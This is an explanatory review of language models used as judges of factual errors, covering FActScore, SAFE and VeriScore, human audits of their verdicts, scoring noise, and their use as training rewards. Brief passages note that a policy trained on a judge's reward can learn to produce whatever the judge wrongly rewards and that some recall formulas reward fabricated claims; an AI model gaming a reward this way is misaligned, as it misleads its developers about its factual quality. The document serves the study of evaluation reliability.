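# Language models as judges of factual errors: reliability, cost, and use in checking cheaper training rewards

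## How does a language model count the factual errors in a text?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that mixes true statements with invented ones, called hallucinations. Finding hallucinations by hand is slow, because a 150-word biography can contain 35 or 40 separate facts and someone has to look up each one. Since about 2023, researchers have given much of this work to a second language model, called a *judge*. The judge lists the factual statements in the text, compares each with a body of evidence and counts the errors. Researchers use these counts to rank models by how much they hallucinate. They can also use them to train a model to hallucinate less, since a training algorithm can adjust a model to improve a numerical score.

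The judge counts *claims*, which are single checkable statements extracted from the text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for most later work, calls a claim an atomic fact and defines it as "a short sentence conveying one piece of information". Whole sentences are too coarse to count. In the ChatGPT biographies that *FActScore* examined, a sentence held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A judge that had to pass or fail whole sentences would either reject a mostly accurate text or need a grade of "partly supported", on which people tend to disagree.

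Such a judge counts *unsupported* claims, meaning claims that the evidence it is given does not support. Some of these claims are true, so they are not strictly errors. Min and colleagues chose this measure deliberately because sources conflict. They asked only whether a source that readers trust supports the claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense.

A claim judged "unsupported" may still be true. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) gave human annotators 320 claims from model responses, each with up to ten Google results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradiction was so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one class, "unsupported". The search results contradicted only one in sixteen of the claims in this class. The rest could be fabricated, or true but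 not stated in any search result. In a separate set of 80 claims that Song and colleagues reviewed, the automatic judge had marked as unsupported the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era.

A supported claim can also be false. Min and colleagues describe a case in which PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, repeated a Wikipedia sentence about a film's awards, even though a table in Wikipedia showed that the sentence was wrong.

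### Four things a judge can check against

For short questions, the makers of a test can write down the correct answer, called the *gold answer*, in advance. The judge then only has to decide whether the response matches it. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) uses a language model as the judge because the same answer can appear as an alias, an abbreviation or a paraphrase, which a program that compares strings would miss. The judge receives the question, the gold answer and the response, and is not asked to verify anything from its own memory. This method doesn't work for open questions, such as a request for a person's biography, because they have no single correct answer.

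A *supplied document* is the natural evidence when the task starts from a text, as with a summary, and the judge tests whether the response stays within what the document says. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) calls a failure of this test a faithfulness hallucination and separates it from a factual hallucination, which contradicts established facts. A response can be unfaithful without being false, as when a summary silently corrects a wrong date in its source.

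For open questions without a document, most current judges rely on *web search results*. The web covers far more than any one encyclopedia, but the judge usually receives only titles and snippets of a sentence or two. The snippets may be about a different person with the same name.

Finally, the judge can rely on its *own memory*, the facts stored in its parameters during training. Min and colleagues tested this by giving a model only the claim, followed by "True or False?". This method costs the least to run but is the weakest, because the judge can lack or garble the same facts as the model it is checking. Variants that gave the judge retrieved passages did consistently better.

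The result depends heavily on which of these sources the judge uses. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked one set of model-written biographies twice with the same judge, once against web search and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the model without further training, the average share of supported claims was 35% with web search and 14% with Wikipedia. A factuality score therefore means little unless the reader knows which source the judge used.

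### The count, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Elin Torvask, an invented engineer, and receives this:

> Elin Torvask was a Norwegian engineer, born in Bergen in 1901. She designed the Skarvholm lighthouse, which opened in 1936. As a student she rowed for her university. Bergen lies on the west coast of Norway. She died in 1978.

The judge first *extracts* the claims. It finds three in the opening sentence (her profession and nationality, her place of birth, and her year of birth), two in the second, and one in each of the others.

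The judge then has to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She designed the Skarvholm lighthouse" is useless as a search query because nothing in it identifies "she", so the judge replaces the pronoun with the name. A pipeline that skips this step searches for the ambiguous claims and counts them as unsupported when it finds nothing.

Next comes *retrieval*. A program, or the judge itself, turns each claim into a query and collects passages. The judge reads the claim together with the passages and gives a *verdict*. For the Torvask biography the result might look like this:

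| Claim | True? | What the search returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elin Torvask was a Norwegian engineer | yes | an encyclopedia entry that agrees | supported |
| Elin Torvask was born in Bergen | yes | the same entry | supported |
| Elin Torvask was born in 1901 | yes | the same entry | supported |
| Elin Torvask designed the Skarvholm lighthouse | yes | a page on lighthouses | supported |
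| The Skarvholm lighthouse opened in 1936 | no | the same page, which gives 1938 | unsupported |
| Elin Torvask rowed for her university | yes | nothing; only a printed club newsletter records it | unsupported |
| Bergen lies on the west coast of Norway | yes, but irrelevant | many pages | supported |
| Elin Torvask died in 1978 | yes | an obituary | supported |

The last step is to *add up*. With S for the number of supported claims and T for the number of all extracted claims, *factual precision* is

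P = S / T

and here P = 6/8 = 0.75. Seven of the eight claims are true, so the judge has understated the accuracy of the text by one claim, the rowing. It has also given full credit for a remark about the geography of Norway that nobody asked for. Neither of these is a malfunction, since the judge gave the correct verdict on the evidence it had in every row.

The score also depends on how finely the judge divides the text into claims. If it had split the first claim into "was Norwegian" and "was an engineer", both supported, the same text would have scored 7/9, or 0.78.

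### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The three best-known versions of this procedure differ in the steps that are awkward in the Torvask example. FActScore was first measured by hand. Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and hired annotators to check the facts against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's facts, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's. Checking cost about $4 a biography, which was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so they automated it. In the automatic version, one language model splits the text into facts, a retriever finds passages in Wikipedia, and a second language model uses the passages to judge each fact true or false. Where the software exposes the second model's probabilities for the words "True" and "False", the answer is the word with the higher probability. A system's score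 is the average of P over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count against it.

Min and colleagues state that the definition rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting all three, but most other writing does not. The method also had narrower technical limits. It did not resolve pronouns, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty yielded the fact "His notable film credits include The Game", with no indication of whose credits these were.

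SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. *FactBench* (2024) notes that SAFE kept FActScore's extraction component. It adds a step that rewrites each fact to stand alone and another that drops facts irrelevant to the user's question. SAFE then searches Google instead of Wikipedia, with the language model writing its own queries over several rounds and reasoning about the results, which *PASS-FC* (2025) singles out as the main innovation.

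Each addition can cause new errors. *VeriFact* (2025) points out that the rewriting can distort the original sentence's meaning. More searching does not always help either. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which SAFE sent five queries for one fact, received repetitive and misleading snippets, and wrongly accepted that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

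VeriScore, from Song and colleagues, extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail about time and place to identify it. It skips opinion, advice and fiction, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including sentences that no evidence could settle. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better", "3.2 is a number", and four overlapping statements about Longwood House, including that it is a place. VeriScore's extractor found 0.03 claims per sentence in creative stories and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books, which is roughly the desired pattern. When three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

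VeriScore also drops the separate rewriting step. The extracting model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names as it extracts the claims. VeriScore then searches Google using the claim itself as the query. A claim passes only if the results support every part of it. This rule suits short factual statements better than long ones. A claim that a championship victory "solidified" someone's reputation can fail even when the search confirms both the victory and the reputation, because no page states the link between them.

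VeriScore also drops the relevance check, which Song and colleagues found added time and cost and discarded checkable claims. The three methods therefore treat the sentence about Bergen differently. VeriScore counts it as a supported claim, which gives the 6/8 above. SAFE, if its relevance check works as intended, removes it before verification and gives 5/7, or 0.71. FActScore's human annotators had a third label, "irrelevant", and the published figures show that facts with this label stayed in the denominator. ChatGPT's 58.3% is a 50.0% share of supported facts divided by an 85.8% share of all facts, including irrelevant ones. The Torvask biography gets 5/8, or 0.63, under that rule.

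Real model output contains many sentences like the one about Bergen. Amatya and colleagues call them filler claims and found them in roughly two fifths of the biographies from every model that answered at length. One model's answer about the garden designer Diego Suarez included the claim that garden designers consider the climate, which VeriScore marked as supported. When Amatya and colleagues stopped giving credit for such claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions.

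VeriScore has nonetheless become a common choice, and researchers have kept using it through several generations of the models that run it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and Amatya and colleagues base their comparison of training methods on it.

### Why precision needs a partner

Precision doesn't measure how much a text tells the reader. A model that answered the Torvask question with the single sentence "Elin Torvask was a Norwegian engineer" would score 1.0, higher than the fuller biography. Min and colleagues acknowledged this problem but did not solve it. SAFE added a measure of *recall* to address it, and VeriScore adopted this approach.

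True recall would need a list of everything worth saying about the subject, and no such list exists. The substitute is a fixed budget K, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. In the form that Song and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues use, recall is

R_K = min(1, S / K)

and the final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K),

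with a score of zero when S is zero. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so a text cannot make up for very low recall with perfect precision. With K = 10, the Torvask biography has R_K = 6/10 = 0.6 and F1@K = 0.67. The one-sentence answer has P = 1, R_K = 0.1 and F1@K = 0.18.

As long as S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to F1@K = 2S / (T + K). Each additional claim adds one to the denominator, and a supported claim also adds two to the numerator. Adding a doubtful claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds S / (T + K), which is half the current score. For the Torvask biography that threshold is 6/18, so any additional claim with a better than one-in-three chance of being supported would raise the expected score. This incentive is tolerable when F1@K is used to grade finished texts, but using it as a training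 target would reward a model for guessing.

Published definitions of the score differ in how they compute recall. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) and *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) count all claims, T / K, whereas the formula above counts only supported ones, S / K. With T / K, adding a false claim can raise the score. For example, when K = 10, a text with six supported claims and no others scores 0.75 under both versions. Adding one fabricated claim lowers the score to 0.71 with S / K but raises it to 0.77 with T / K, because the fabrication counts towards recall.

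K is also a convention. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all the tested models, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, K changes when the set of models changes. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from one model with several values of K and got 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29, so two F1@K scores are comparable only if they use the same K.

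### From a count to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. It generates responses by sampling, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Each sampled response is a *rollout*. A procedure assigns each rollout a number, the *reward*, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the process repeats.

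In mathematics the reward is easy to compute because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that long factual answers have no such checker. The closest available substitute is a judge that counts supported claims.

Much current work uses a family of algorithms that compare rollouts with each other, of which Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the best known. For each prompt the policy produces a group of N responses. The algorithm computes the mean reward of the group and gives each response an *advantage*, its distance from that mean:

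A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N) / N

Suppose the policy writes four biographies of Elin Torvask, with F1@K scores of 0.67, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.48. The mean is 0.60, so the advantages are +0.07, +0.15, −0.10 and −0.12. Training makes the first two texts more probable and the last two less probable. To keep each step small, the algorithm caps the credit it gives for a change in probability, and usually also penalizes the policy for drifting away from the original model. Chen and colleagues use the advantage in this form. Wang and colleagues follow the original version of the algorithm, which also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

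Because rewards are compared within a group, the judge's mistakes matter when they differ between responses. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the four rewards have in common, so a judge that is too harsh by the same amount on every response does no harm. But if only one of the four biographies mentions the rowing and the judge wrongly marks it as false, that biography's reward falls relative to the others, and the policy learns to leave out a true statement. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small accidental differences. Rewards of 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61 become roughly −1, +1, −1 and +1, even if the difference of 0.01 arises only because the judge split a sentence differently the second time.

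A single advantage also covers the whole response, so training reinforces every word of the best biography equally, including the wrong opening date of the lighthouse. This is one reason researchers look for *dense* rewards. The term is used in several ways, but at a minimum it means that the judge computes a reward for every rollout throughout training. Often the reward is also graded. Chen and colleagues, for example, start from the share of supported claims, S / (T + 1), and add terms for the amount of detail and for relevance, whereas Wang and colleagues give +1 for a correct short answer and −1 for anything else, plus a small bonus for correct format.

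The densest kind assigns credit within the text. Huang and Chen treat a sentence as a good example only if the evidence supports every claim in it, so the sentence about the lighthouse would count against the model while its neighbours counted in its favour. (They score batches of responses before each round of training, which makes theirs a halfway case and not reinforcement learning on fresh rollouts.)

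A judge used as a dense training reward has to run throughout training, so its speed limits how fast the model can be trained. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild VeriScore to run in parallel before they could use it this way. The judge's mistakes also affect every update, and the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

The other use keeps the judge outside the training loop. The reward is instead a *cheap signal*, an automatic metric that costs far less than the judge. The judge scores only a sample of responses, and the developers compare the two sets of scores to decide whether to trust the cheap signal. A judge used this way is called a *validation oracle*, although it is the same fallible pipeline as before. It runs less often, and its mistakes can affect the decision about the metric but not each step of the training.

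Rajendhran and colleagues made a similar comparison, but to validate an evaluation metric rather than a reward already in use. They trained a small 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims in a response in a single pass, then compared its scores with those of the full VeriScore pipeline. The correlation was 0.80 over individual responses and 0.94 over the average scores of whole systems. The higher figure is relevant for ranking finished models, but a reward has to distinguish between individual responses. In GRPO, those responses come from the same policy and answer the same prompt, and neither correlation measures agreement within such a narrow group.

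## How often is the judge right?

Two automatic judges can agree and both be wrong, so people have to label the same material by hand to find out how often a judge is right. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it has to decide. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models about invented companies, stars and buildings. Their judge only had to decide whether each response refused or committed to an answer, which requires no outside evidence. When they checked 200 random responses by hand, all the judge's labels were correct. Judges make many more mistakes when they have to decide whether ten search results support a claim.

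### An audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore, a claim-counting judge. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims that VeriScore had extracted from the responses of six models, five trained for factuality and one not. For each claim, they saw the prompt, the sentence the claim came from and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They had to ignore what they already knew about the subject. A claim counted as supported only if the results stated or clearly implied every part of it. If the results did not settle the matter, the annotators chose "cannot tell", which the analysis treats as unsupported because VeriScore does. Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

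The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled. On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same answer as they did 84% of the time. These percentages can't be used to rank VeriScore against people, because the 203 claims exclude every claim the annotators disputed, and those are probably the hard ones. In a fairer comparison, with each annotator separately, VeriScore matched one on 80% of claims and the other on 75%, so it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

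Raw agreement can look high when one label is very common. Two people who each called 90% of claims supported, choosing at random, would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each party uses each label,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the audit, chance would have produced about 55% agreement, so VeriScore's 84.2% agreement with the consensus gives a kappa of (0.842 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.65. The two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.50.

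VeriScore's mistakes were lopsided. The annotators' consensus confirmed 97% of the claims that it had accepted, but only 65% of those that it had rejected. Working back from the published rates gives roughly these counts:

| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore accepted | 118 | 4 | 122 |
| VeriScore rejected | 28 | 53 | 81 |

For the 28 claims in the lower left, the annotators found support in the search results that VeriScore missed. The rowing claim in the Torvask biography was different, because it was true but absent from the search results. Both problems lower the score, so VeriScore's precision is more likely to be too low than too high, as Amatya and colleagues conclude.

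The model used to remove filler claims showed the same pattern. Annotators confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim as relevant but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The reported loss of precision after filtering is therefore an upper bound.

### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Suppose VeriScore extracts 30 claims from a biography, accepts 12 and rejects 18. It reports a precision of 12/30 = 0.40, with 18 apparent errors. If the audit's rates carry over to this text, the expected number of supported claims is

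0.97 × 12 + 0.35 × 18 = 11.6 + 6.3 ≈ 18,

which gives a precision of about 0.60. The text then has about 12 unsupported claims, and the judge's error count was half as high again as it should have been. For any reported precision p, the corrected value is 0.97p + 0.35(1 − p), or 0.35 + 0.62p.

The assumption that the rates carry over is strong. The 65% comes from about 81 claims, so sampling error in that rate alone could put the corrected precision anywhere from roughly 0.54 to 0.66. Those 81 claims may also be unrepresentative. Amatya and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, but rejected claims make up only two fifths of those with a consensus label, so the annotators must have reached consensus on far fewer of them. VeriScore's accuracy on the claims without consensus is unknown.

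The rates also depend on how accurate the text is. If every claim in a text is supported, every rejection is a mistake, and the share of rejections that are correct falls from 65% to zero. It is therefore risky to apply the rates from one audit to a much better or worse model.

For text similar to what Amatya and colleagues audited, 0.60 is a better estimate of the true share of supported claims than 0.45, the figure obtained from the table's columns. VeriScore accepted 81% of the about 146 claims that the annotators called supported and wrongly accepted 7% of the 57 that they called unsupported. If x is the true share of supported claims, the reported precision should be 0.81x + 0.07(1 − x), and setting this equal to 0.40 gives x = 0.45. The two estimates differ because the auditors picked claims by verdict, so accepted claims make up 60% of the table but only 40% of the biography. This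 distorts the column percentages, which measure how often VeriScore accepted supported and unsupported claims. It doesn't distort the row percentages, which measure what share of accepted and rejected claims were supported. An estimate for other text requires labeling a new sample.

### What moves the score when the text stays the same

An audit measures whether verdicts are right, but not whether the same text gets the same score twice. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The number of claims, which is the denominator of the precision score, can therefore change between runs before the judge gives any verdict.

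This noise is large enough to hide real effects. In one experiment with SAFE, Amatya and colleagues scored the same model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points (confidence interval −2.1 to +5.0). They were trying to confirm an improvement of only 2.7 points in another model. They could confirm it only by scoring both models on 190 prompts in one session, with the same judge and search tool. The gain was again 2.7 points, but comparing the models prompt by prompt narrowed the interval to between 1.3 and 4.2.

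Other choices change the score much more. Checking claims against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered scores by about 20 points for every trained model that answered at length, as it had for the untrained model, because the articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Regenerating one set of test questions shifted the same model's scores by about 19 points. The rule for scoring responses that contain no checkable claim can matter even more. One trained model answered general questions with a word or two, and often produced such responses. Its precision was 0.10 when they counted as zero and 0.78 when Amatya and colleagues left them out.

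On short answers, which the judge compares with a reference answer, changing the judge changed many labels but had a smaller effect on accuracy. Amatya and colleagues regraded TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with the open model gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o. Up to a third of the labels changed, but the models' accuracy rose by only two to six points, because some changes offset each other and others moved responses between "incorrect" and "not attempted". On SimpleQA, where the untrained model declined four questions in five, accuracy hardly changed.

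Rankings tend to be steadier than these absolute figures. If VeriScore makes mistakes at the same rates on two systems, each system's corrected precision is 0.35 + 0.62p, where p is its reported precision. Reported precisions of 0.40 and 0.50 then become 0.60 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The TruthfulQA regrading fits this pattern, since the two models that did badly under GPT-4o were also far behind under the open judge. The two best models swapped places, but they were only about a point apart under either judge.

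The ranking of systems is reliable only while the judge's error rates are similar across them, and they were no longer similar when the source changed from web search to Wikipedia. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web search but above it with Wikipedia, where the difference was statistically significant for the model trained with the reward of Chen and colleagues. The responses were identical, so whether a researcher would have reported a gain from that training depended on the source. A conclusion can change even when the ranking holds. When Amatya and colleagues raised the recall budget K from 20 to 23 for biographies and from 19 to 21 for general questions, the models stayed in the same order apart from one tie, but the only significant gain in F1@K disappeared.

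### Checking claims against a supplied document

Some of this instability comes from the search. When the judge receives a fixed document, everyone works from the same evidence, so the remaining mistakes come from misreading it. The standard test of this skill is LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 human-labelled claims, each paired with a document to check it against, drawn from eleven datasets. Its leaderboard uses *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported claims that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so a judge that accepted every claim would score 50%.

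The best results from 2026 are just under 80%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51 for their company's system, against 79.45 for the best entry on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. Their confidence interval is about two points wide, so this is a tie. They were testing their own company's product, but they finalized the system before the test and ran every claim once.

Progress has been slow. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) lists scores of 75.9 for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, 77.4 for a small specialized checker, and 76.3 for the paper's own method. That method splits the claim into facts, searches the document for each fact's subject, description and relation, and then checks whether the rest can be inferred.

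Accuracy varies widely between datasets. GauntletScore reached 90.6% on one dataset and 60.0% on ExpertQA, where the six best systems on the leaderboard all scored between 59% and 61%. Either the ExpertQA claims are unusually hard to check or many of their labels are wrong, but the scores alone don't show which.

Judges can also err in the opposite direction to VeriScore and report too high a precision. Two of the three models in GauntletScore are what Hobbs and Hinson call decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. Used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims but rejected only about 67% of unsupported ones. If a text had 18 supported claims and 12 unsupported ones, such a judge would accept about 16 of the supported claims and 4 of the unsupported ones. It would therefore report a precision of 0.67, when the true precision is 0.60.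 In the earlier example, VeriScore reported 0.40 for a text with the same estimated precision. VeriScore's rule that the evidence must support every part of a claim probably explains some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a correction worked out for one judge cannot be used for another.

The third model in GauntletScore, a general-purpose frontier model, was the strictest of the three. The combined system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. It accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than the frontier model alone, and rejected 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Their balanced accuracy did not differ significantly. But when both decision models were highly confident that a claim was supported, as they were for 20% of the claims, they were right 98.7% of the time.

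The FACTS Benchmark Suite from Google DeepMind (2025) ranks models by the average accuracy of the answers they write across four benchmarks, with 3,513 examples released publicly. A high score therefore does not show that a model can check someone else's answers, although FACTS results are sometimes taken as evidence about judges.

### Finding every error in a summary

In LLM-AggreFact the judge receives one claim at a time. To count the errors in a whole text, it must also find them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called FINAL, which contains 1,405 summaries and their source texts. Each known inconsistency has a plain-language description, for example that the summary gives both astronauts' ages as 39 when the source gives one as 38. The judge reads the source and the summary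 and lists the inconsistencies it finds. GPT-4o then matches that list against the known inconsistencies. Human checks found that this matching had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

Precision is the share of the judge's reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that it reports. The best of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.67. The average F1 over the four models was 0.60, but it fell to 0.55 when Peisakhovsky and colleagues made the models split each summary into atomic facts first, as FActScore does. Ye and colleagues found a small benefit from splitting on their benchmarks, so its effect may depend on whether the judge is checking given claims or searching for errors.

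A judge's count of errors can be more accurate than its list of them. If a summary has three errors, a judge with the best model's precision and recall would typically find two and add one false alarm, which gives the correct count of three from a partly wrong list. In general, the number of reported errors equals the true number multiplied by recall and divided by precision. For this model, recall divided by precision is 0.67/0.66, or almost exactly 1. That ratio depends on the prompt. With a plain prompt and no examples, the same model had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.26, so it reported only a third as many errors as there were.

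The judge's most common misses were details that were true but absent from the source. If an article mentions a spacecraft landing on an asteroid and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, the judge tends not to flag the name. To test whether the models' own knowledge caused these misses, annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, and the judge then caught 88% of them. The most common false alarms occurred when the judge failed to draw a simple inference from the source, or when it flagged information that the summary had left out, although the prompt covered only what the summary contained.

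All four models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. But gains on LLM-AggreFact since then have been small, so the problem may remain.

### Changed wording and layout

A dependable judge should give the same verdict when a response changes only in form. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software to test this. The software takes a response with a known score and alters its spacing, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter without changing the content. It also produces versions that should receive the opposite score and submits some responses several times unchanged. Of the four judges tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none was dependable in every test.

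On HarmBench, where the judge decides whether a response is harmful, the judges gave the expected answer for 50% to 62% of responses after layout changes (spacing or indentation) and for 72% after a paraphrase. On FORTRESS, a test of misuse that threatens national security or public safety, they did better after layout changes (73% to 83%) than after a paraphrase (58%). They did worst on student essays graded from 1 to 6, giving the expected grade for 35% to 53% of essays after layout changes and for 38% in the test that repeated identical inputs.

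These numbers are rough because most of the tests used ten original responses per benchmark. The score also counts matches with the expected label, so a judge that already disagreed with the label would fail even if the new layout had no effect. None of the four benchmarks involves counting factual errors, and giving a yes-or-no verdict on one claim at a time is closer to the two safety tests than to the essays.

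Ye and colleagues found a more reassuring result for fact-checking. When they had ChatGPT and Gemini reword the judge's instructions, average accuracy on LLM-AggreFact changed by no more than half a point. But they changed the instructions, whereas Dev and colleagues changed the text the judge assessed. Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual verdicts flip in both directions, as the regrading of TruthfulQA showed.

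### Is agreement with people the right test?

Every figure so far compares a judge with human labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers adopted language models as judges before showing that this comparison is an adequate test of them. The paper uses two terms from measurement theory in the social sciences. A measure is *reliable* if repeated use gives consistent results, and *valid* if its scores reflect the concept it is supposed to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. VeriScore has both kinds of error, since its claim lists change from run to run and it rejects too many supported claims.

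Researchers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this shows little if the human scores are poorly defined. In their example, SummEval, people rated summaries for qualities such as fluency, comparing five at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies used these ratings to validate language models as judges, but gave the models different definitions of fluency or none, had them score summaries singly or in pairs, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A correlation between the two sets of scores does not establish that both measure fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can look artificially high when the human raters were unsure.

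The objection is weaker for factual claims than for fluency, because "do these passages support this sentence?" is a much clearer question. People still sometimes answer it incorrectly. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked the dataset from which they built FINAL, they found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, and they dropped 181 summaries because they could not decide whether a suspected error was real. On 150 examples that two people labelled, agreement (kappa) was 0.73, higher than the 0.50 in the VeriScore audit but well short of perfect.

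Some of a judge's apparent mistakes are really the annotators', and a rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the two annotators in the VeriScore audit made mistakes equally often and independently of each other. If each was right with probability q, they would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.78 gives q ≈ 0.87, so even a perfect judge would have matched either annotator on only 87% of the claims. VeriScore matched them on 77% on average, which under the same assumptions means that it was right about 87% of the time, as often as one of the annotators. It would then match their consensus on 85% of claims, close to the 84% that Amatya and colleagues observed.

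The calculation fails if the mistakes are not independent, and they may well not be. Two people and a language model can misread a vague claim or a confusing snippet in the same way, and then their agreement is no evidence that they are right. The defence also supports only the use of VeriScore in place of a single annotator who reads the same search results. It does not settle whether a count of unsupported claims measures what a reader would call the factual errors in a text, which is the question of validity that Chehbouni and colleagues raise.

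## How does the judge itself hallucinate?

A judge can reach a wrong verdict by overlooking a line in the evidence. It can also make something up, as the model it checks does, which is called *self-hallucination*. The biography of Elin Torvask has one real error, the lighthouse's opening date (1936 instead of 1938), and can illustrate four kinds of self-hallucination, along with two common mistakes that involve no fabrication.

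| What goes wrong | Example | Effect on the error count |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | The judge lists "Elin Torvask supervised the building of the lighthouse", which the text never states | One error too many, if the search finds nothing |
| False memory | The search results give Bergen as her birthplace, but the judge "remembers" Oslo and rejects the claim | One error too many |
| Invented flaw | The judge reports that the text gives two different years for her death | One error too many |
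| False reason | The judge rightly rejects the 1936 date, but explains that nobody ever built the lighthouse | None |
| Plain miss (not a hallucination) | The judge overlooks the year 1938 on the page and accepts 1936 | One error too few |
| Failed search (not a hallucination) | The judge rejects the true claim about rowing because the search found nothing | One error too many |

The judge can invent claims when it rewrites a sentence to stand alone, for example by replacing "her university" with "the University of Oslo".

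When a judge gives a false reason for a correct verdict, the error count doesn't change, so an audit that compares only verdicts will never find the mistake. The false reason still causes harm if someone uses it to correct the text.

A better search would correct the verdict on the rowing claim, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that the judge made up. Accuracy figures don't separate these causes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 2,675 responses in which human annotators had marked anything that conflicted with the source documents or went beyond them. The general-purpose model gpt-6-sol wrongly flagged 28.8% of the clean responses and missed 5.9% of the hallucinated ones. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, wrongly flagged 3.2% and missed 31.5%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but gpt-6-sol would report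 about 1,390 hallucinated responses and Perplexity Decider about 700, when the actual number was 943.

Around 500 of gpt-6-sol's flags counted as false alarms. Some may be errors the model invented, some misreadings of the source, and some real hallucinations that the annotators missed. Liu and colleagues asked for verdicts without explanations, so the results don't show which flags are which.

### When memory overrides the evidence

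False memory is the best studied of the four kinds. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a response. When the experimenters swapped the reference for a different answer, the judges often ignored it and graded by their own *beliefs*, meaning the answers they give when they have no evidence in front of them. The experimenters then took cases where the original reference contradicted the judge's belief, and replaced that reference with the answer the judge believed. Grading was almost exactly as accurate with the swapped reference as with the original. The judges could evidently follow the procedure, and failed mainly when the reference contradicted their beliefs.

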